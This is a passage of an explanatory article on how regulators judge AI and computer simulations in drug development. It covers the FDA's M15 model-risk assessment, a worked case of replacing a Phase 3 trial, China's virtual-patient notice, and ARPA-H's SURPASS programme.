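| Test pump software before a supervised human trial | High: it replaces the animal tests | Low: staff watch the participants and can stop the pump | Medium |
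| Justify a new dosing schedule for a proven cancer drug | Medium: real trials have shown that the drug works | Medium: levels in the blood might fall too low | Medium |
| Replace the Phase 3 trial of a new drug | High: little else shows that it works | High: many people might take a useless or harmful drug | High |

An example of the second use came in 2018, when the FDA approved a schedule of one dose every four weeks for the cancer drug nivolumab, mainly because models predicted that this schedule would work about as well as smaller doses every two weeks. So regulators will sometimes approve a change to a treatment based on a simulation, but in this case earlier trials had already shown that the drug worked.

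The company also rates model impact, which is how far its plan departs from what regulators normally expect. Dropping a Phase 3 trial would rate high on this too.

### Checking the model

The higher the model risk, the more thoroughly the company should test the model. The FDA distinguishes three kinds of check. Verification looks for mistakes in the code and calculations. Validation compares the model with data and existing knowledge. An applicability assessment examines whether the model and its data suit the intended use.

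The third check is easy to overlook. A model might pass validation on every large trial of drugs that lower LDL cholesterol and still not apply to pelacarsen.

The FDA encourages companies to test models on independent data, and calls this essential for some uses. It also recommends writing down the analysis plan and the criteria for passing in advance. But M15 doesn't specifically require forecasts of future trials, so a company could propose a retrospective test. A regulator would then need to check for data leakage.

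Regulators should also be able to inspect the data and the code. The two sentences Reuters published about BioinvestGPT's method would be far too little, though a company could give regulators the details confidentially.

### Asking to skip a Phase 3 trial

The FDA published draft guidance on AI in January 2025. It sets out seven steps for judging whether a model is credible enough for its context of use. Suppose a company has a drug that clearly lowers lipoprotein(a), like pelacarsen before its Phase 3 trial, and an AI simulation predicts 26% fewer heart attacks and strokes. The company wants to skip the Phase 3 trial and apply for approval.

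1. **Define the question.** Does the drug reduce heart attacks and strokes over five years in people who already have heart disease?
2. **Define the context of use.** The simulation would provide the only direct estimate of the benefit. Phase 2 results show that the drug lowers lipoprotein(a), and genetic studies suggest that this should help.
3. **Assess the model risk.** The influence is high, because no trial has measured the benefit. The consequence of a mistake is also high. In HORIZON, 19 of about 4,160 people on pelacarsen had anaphylaxis. If 100,000 people took a similar drug for as long, about 460 would have this severe allergic reaction, perhaps for no benefit.
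4. **Plan the tests.** The company might promise to predict the results of ten finished heart trials that it hadn't used to build the model, with an agreed margin of error.
5. **Carry out the plan.** Suppose the model gets nine of the ten right.
6. **Report the results.** The company documents the miss and anything it did differently from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate.** It almost certainly isn't. All ten trials tested drugs with other targets, so they can't show whether lowering lipoprotein(a) prevents heart attacks within five years.

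The company could have followed every step correctly and still asked the FDA to approve a drug that doesn't work. The FDA should stop the company at the seventh step, because the model's most important assumption is still untested.

When a model isn't adequate, the draft guidance lets a company test it more rigorously, change it, use it for something else, or add other evidence so that less depends on it. The best evidence to add here is a trial, which could be smaller than HORIZON. HORIZON recorded 1,014 cardiovascular events. If the drug cut events by 26%, a trial with half as many events would still have a 92% chance of a significant result. If the drug did nothing, the trial would have only a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit. The simulation could then save the company much of the cost of a trial as large as HORIZON, and the smaller trial would still protect patients if the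 simulation was wrong.

However, a smaller trial would be more likely to miss a modest benefit. If the true reduction were 15%, it would have about a 45% chance of success, compared with 74% for a trial with as many events as HORIZON. The company would be betting its own money on the forecast, which seems a fair way to share the risk.

### Decisions that need no permission

If the simulation predicts failure, the company can cancel the trial and abandon the drug without convincing the FDA that the model is reliable. Under US rules, a sponsor can withdraw a drug from testing at any time, although it must notify the agency and, if the trial has started, look after the participants.

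| Decision based on a simulation | Does a medicines regulator have to agree? |
|---|---|
| Start human testing with simulated data in place of animal tests | Yes |
| Seek approval without a Phase 3 trial | Yes |
| Cancel a planned trial of an unapproved drug | No |
| Offer less money for a biotech company | No |
| Sell a drugmaker's shares | No |

One exception is when the FDA approves a drug early on condition that the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. A company that cancelled that trial because of a simulation could lose the approval. Securities law also restricts investors, who can generally trade on a forecast made from public information but might not be allowed to trade on one made from a company's confidential trial data.

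M15 doesn't change any of this. In a footnote, the FDA notes that companies also use models for strategy and decisions that they may not need to submit to regulators. The draft AI guidance also excludes drug discovery and internal work that doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

BioinvestGPT's forecasts could therefore influence a takeover without anyone checking the model. This is legal, and there is a good reason to treat drug approvals differently. A wrong approval exposes patients to a bad drug, while a company that wrongly cancels a trial mostly loses its own money, although patients may lose a good drug too. A board could still protect itself by filling in M15's assessment table. If a forecast is the main reason to abandon a drug that might earn billions, the forecast has a lot of influence and a mistake would have serious consequences, so the board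 should ask for much stronger evidence than a handful of correct predictions.

### China encourages virtual patients

Five days after the FDA issued M15, China's drug regulator and three other agencies published a notice encouraging the use of virtual patients. Yicai reports that companies may use digital models to simulate a trial and improve its design before running it. This is a modest permission, since companies elsewhere already run such simulations without asking regulators.

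The notice still seems to have increased demand. The founder of a medical AI company, who spoke under a pseudonym, said four groups of customers had asked him for virtual patients within a month. Qilu Hospital of Shandong University plans to spend about 2.6 million yuan on a system for virtual trials, which would include predicting how well drugs work.

An industry insider told Yicai that the authorities still haven't made clear what evidence a simulation may replace, or what standards it must meet. In most cases, he said, companies can use simulations only in very early research, for example to choose entry criteria. The European opinion on PROCOVA, the method behind Unlearn's digital twins, is much more specific about what companies may do.

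Yicai also points out that companies most want virtual control patients for rare diseases, where real ones are hard to find, but these diseases have the least data for building a model.

### SURPASS

On 30 September 2026 the US government announced SURPASS (Simulation-augmented, Real-time Platform Adaptive Seamless Trials), a programme that could give prediction companies a larger role. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research, will choose teams and support them for five years. Owens (2026), in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*, reports that each team must include a company with a drug to test, and will probably also include one that can predict drug outcomes by computer.

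ARPA-H wants proposals for trials that need fewer patients and move between stages without separate phases, for analyzing data during a trial, and for automating routine work. According to Jensen (2026), in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*, the agency describes the goal as "a continuous learning system rather than a sequence of disconnected trials". Three related projects cover new trial sites, data infrastructure and help for patients with complex cancers.

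This brings predictive AI funding and a chance to be used in real trials. A federal health official said the initiatives could help create a path for using the technology in clinical development, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a reprint of Beasley's article. The FDA has helped plan the programme, whose manager, Daria Fedyukina, told Owens there would be no surprises for regulators. But neither Owens nor Jensen reports a new rule that would let a simulation replace human evidence for approval.

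Fedyukina sees no reason not to aim for a tenfold cut in the cost of developing a drug. Better forecasts are unlikely to achieve that unless trials also become much cheaper. Citeline's success rates imply that companies run about 15 programmes in Phase 1, 7 in Phase 2 and 2 in Phase 3 for every approval. If a programme costs $5 million in Phase 1, $20 million in Phase 2 and $100 million in Phase 3, the total is $415 million per approval. With perfect forecasts before Phase 1, companies would run only the programmes that lead to approval and spend $125 million per approval, 70% less.

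Doctors for America, a group of physicians and medical trainees, objected within a week. In *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026), the group complains that the public hasn't been told how much the programme will cost, how the models will be validated, or how AI systems that handle safety reports will be audited. It wants ARPA-H and the FDA to publish validation criteria and require independent review.

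The group's request is reasonable, because M15 explains how to set a pass mark but leaves the mark itself to each company and its regulator. The group also warns that smaller trials can miss harms, which a model of the drug's benefits wouldn't reveal. European regulators raised the same concern about smaller trials when they assessed digital twins.

Another ARPA-H programme, CATALYST, is closer to the diabetes simulator. It aims to have regulators allow a drug's first human trial on the basis of simulated safety data. ARPA-H acknowledges that robust computer models don't yet play a significant part in how regulators judge whether a new drug is safe for people. CATALYST's task is harder than the diabetes simulator's was in 2008, because a new drug can cause harm in ways nobody has thought to put in the equations. But as with the pump software, doctors would still test the drug in a small,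 closely watched trial before many people took it.

SURPASS could also help show how accurate the forecasts are. Its teams will run real trials with prediction companies, so ARPA-H could require each company to file its forecast, with a probability and an expected effect size, before the first results arrive. The agency would then have a complete set of dated forecasts, including the wrong ones.
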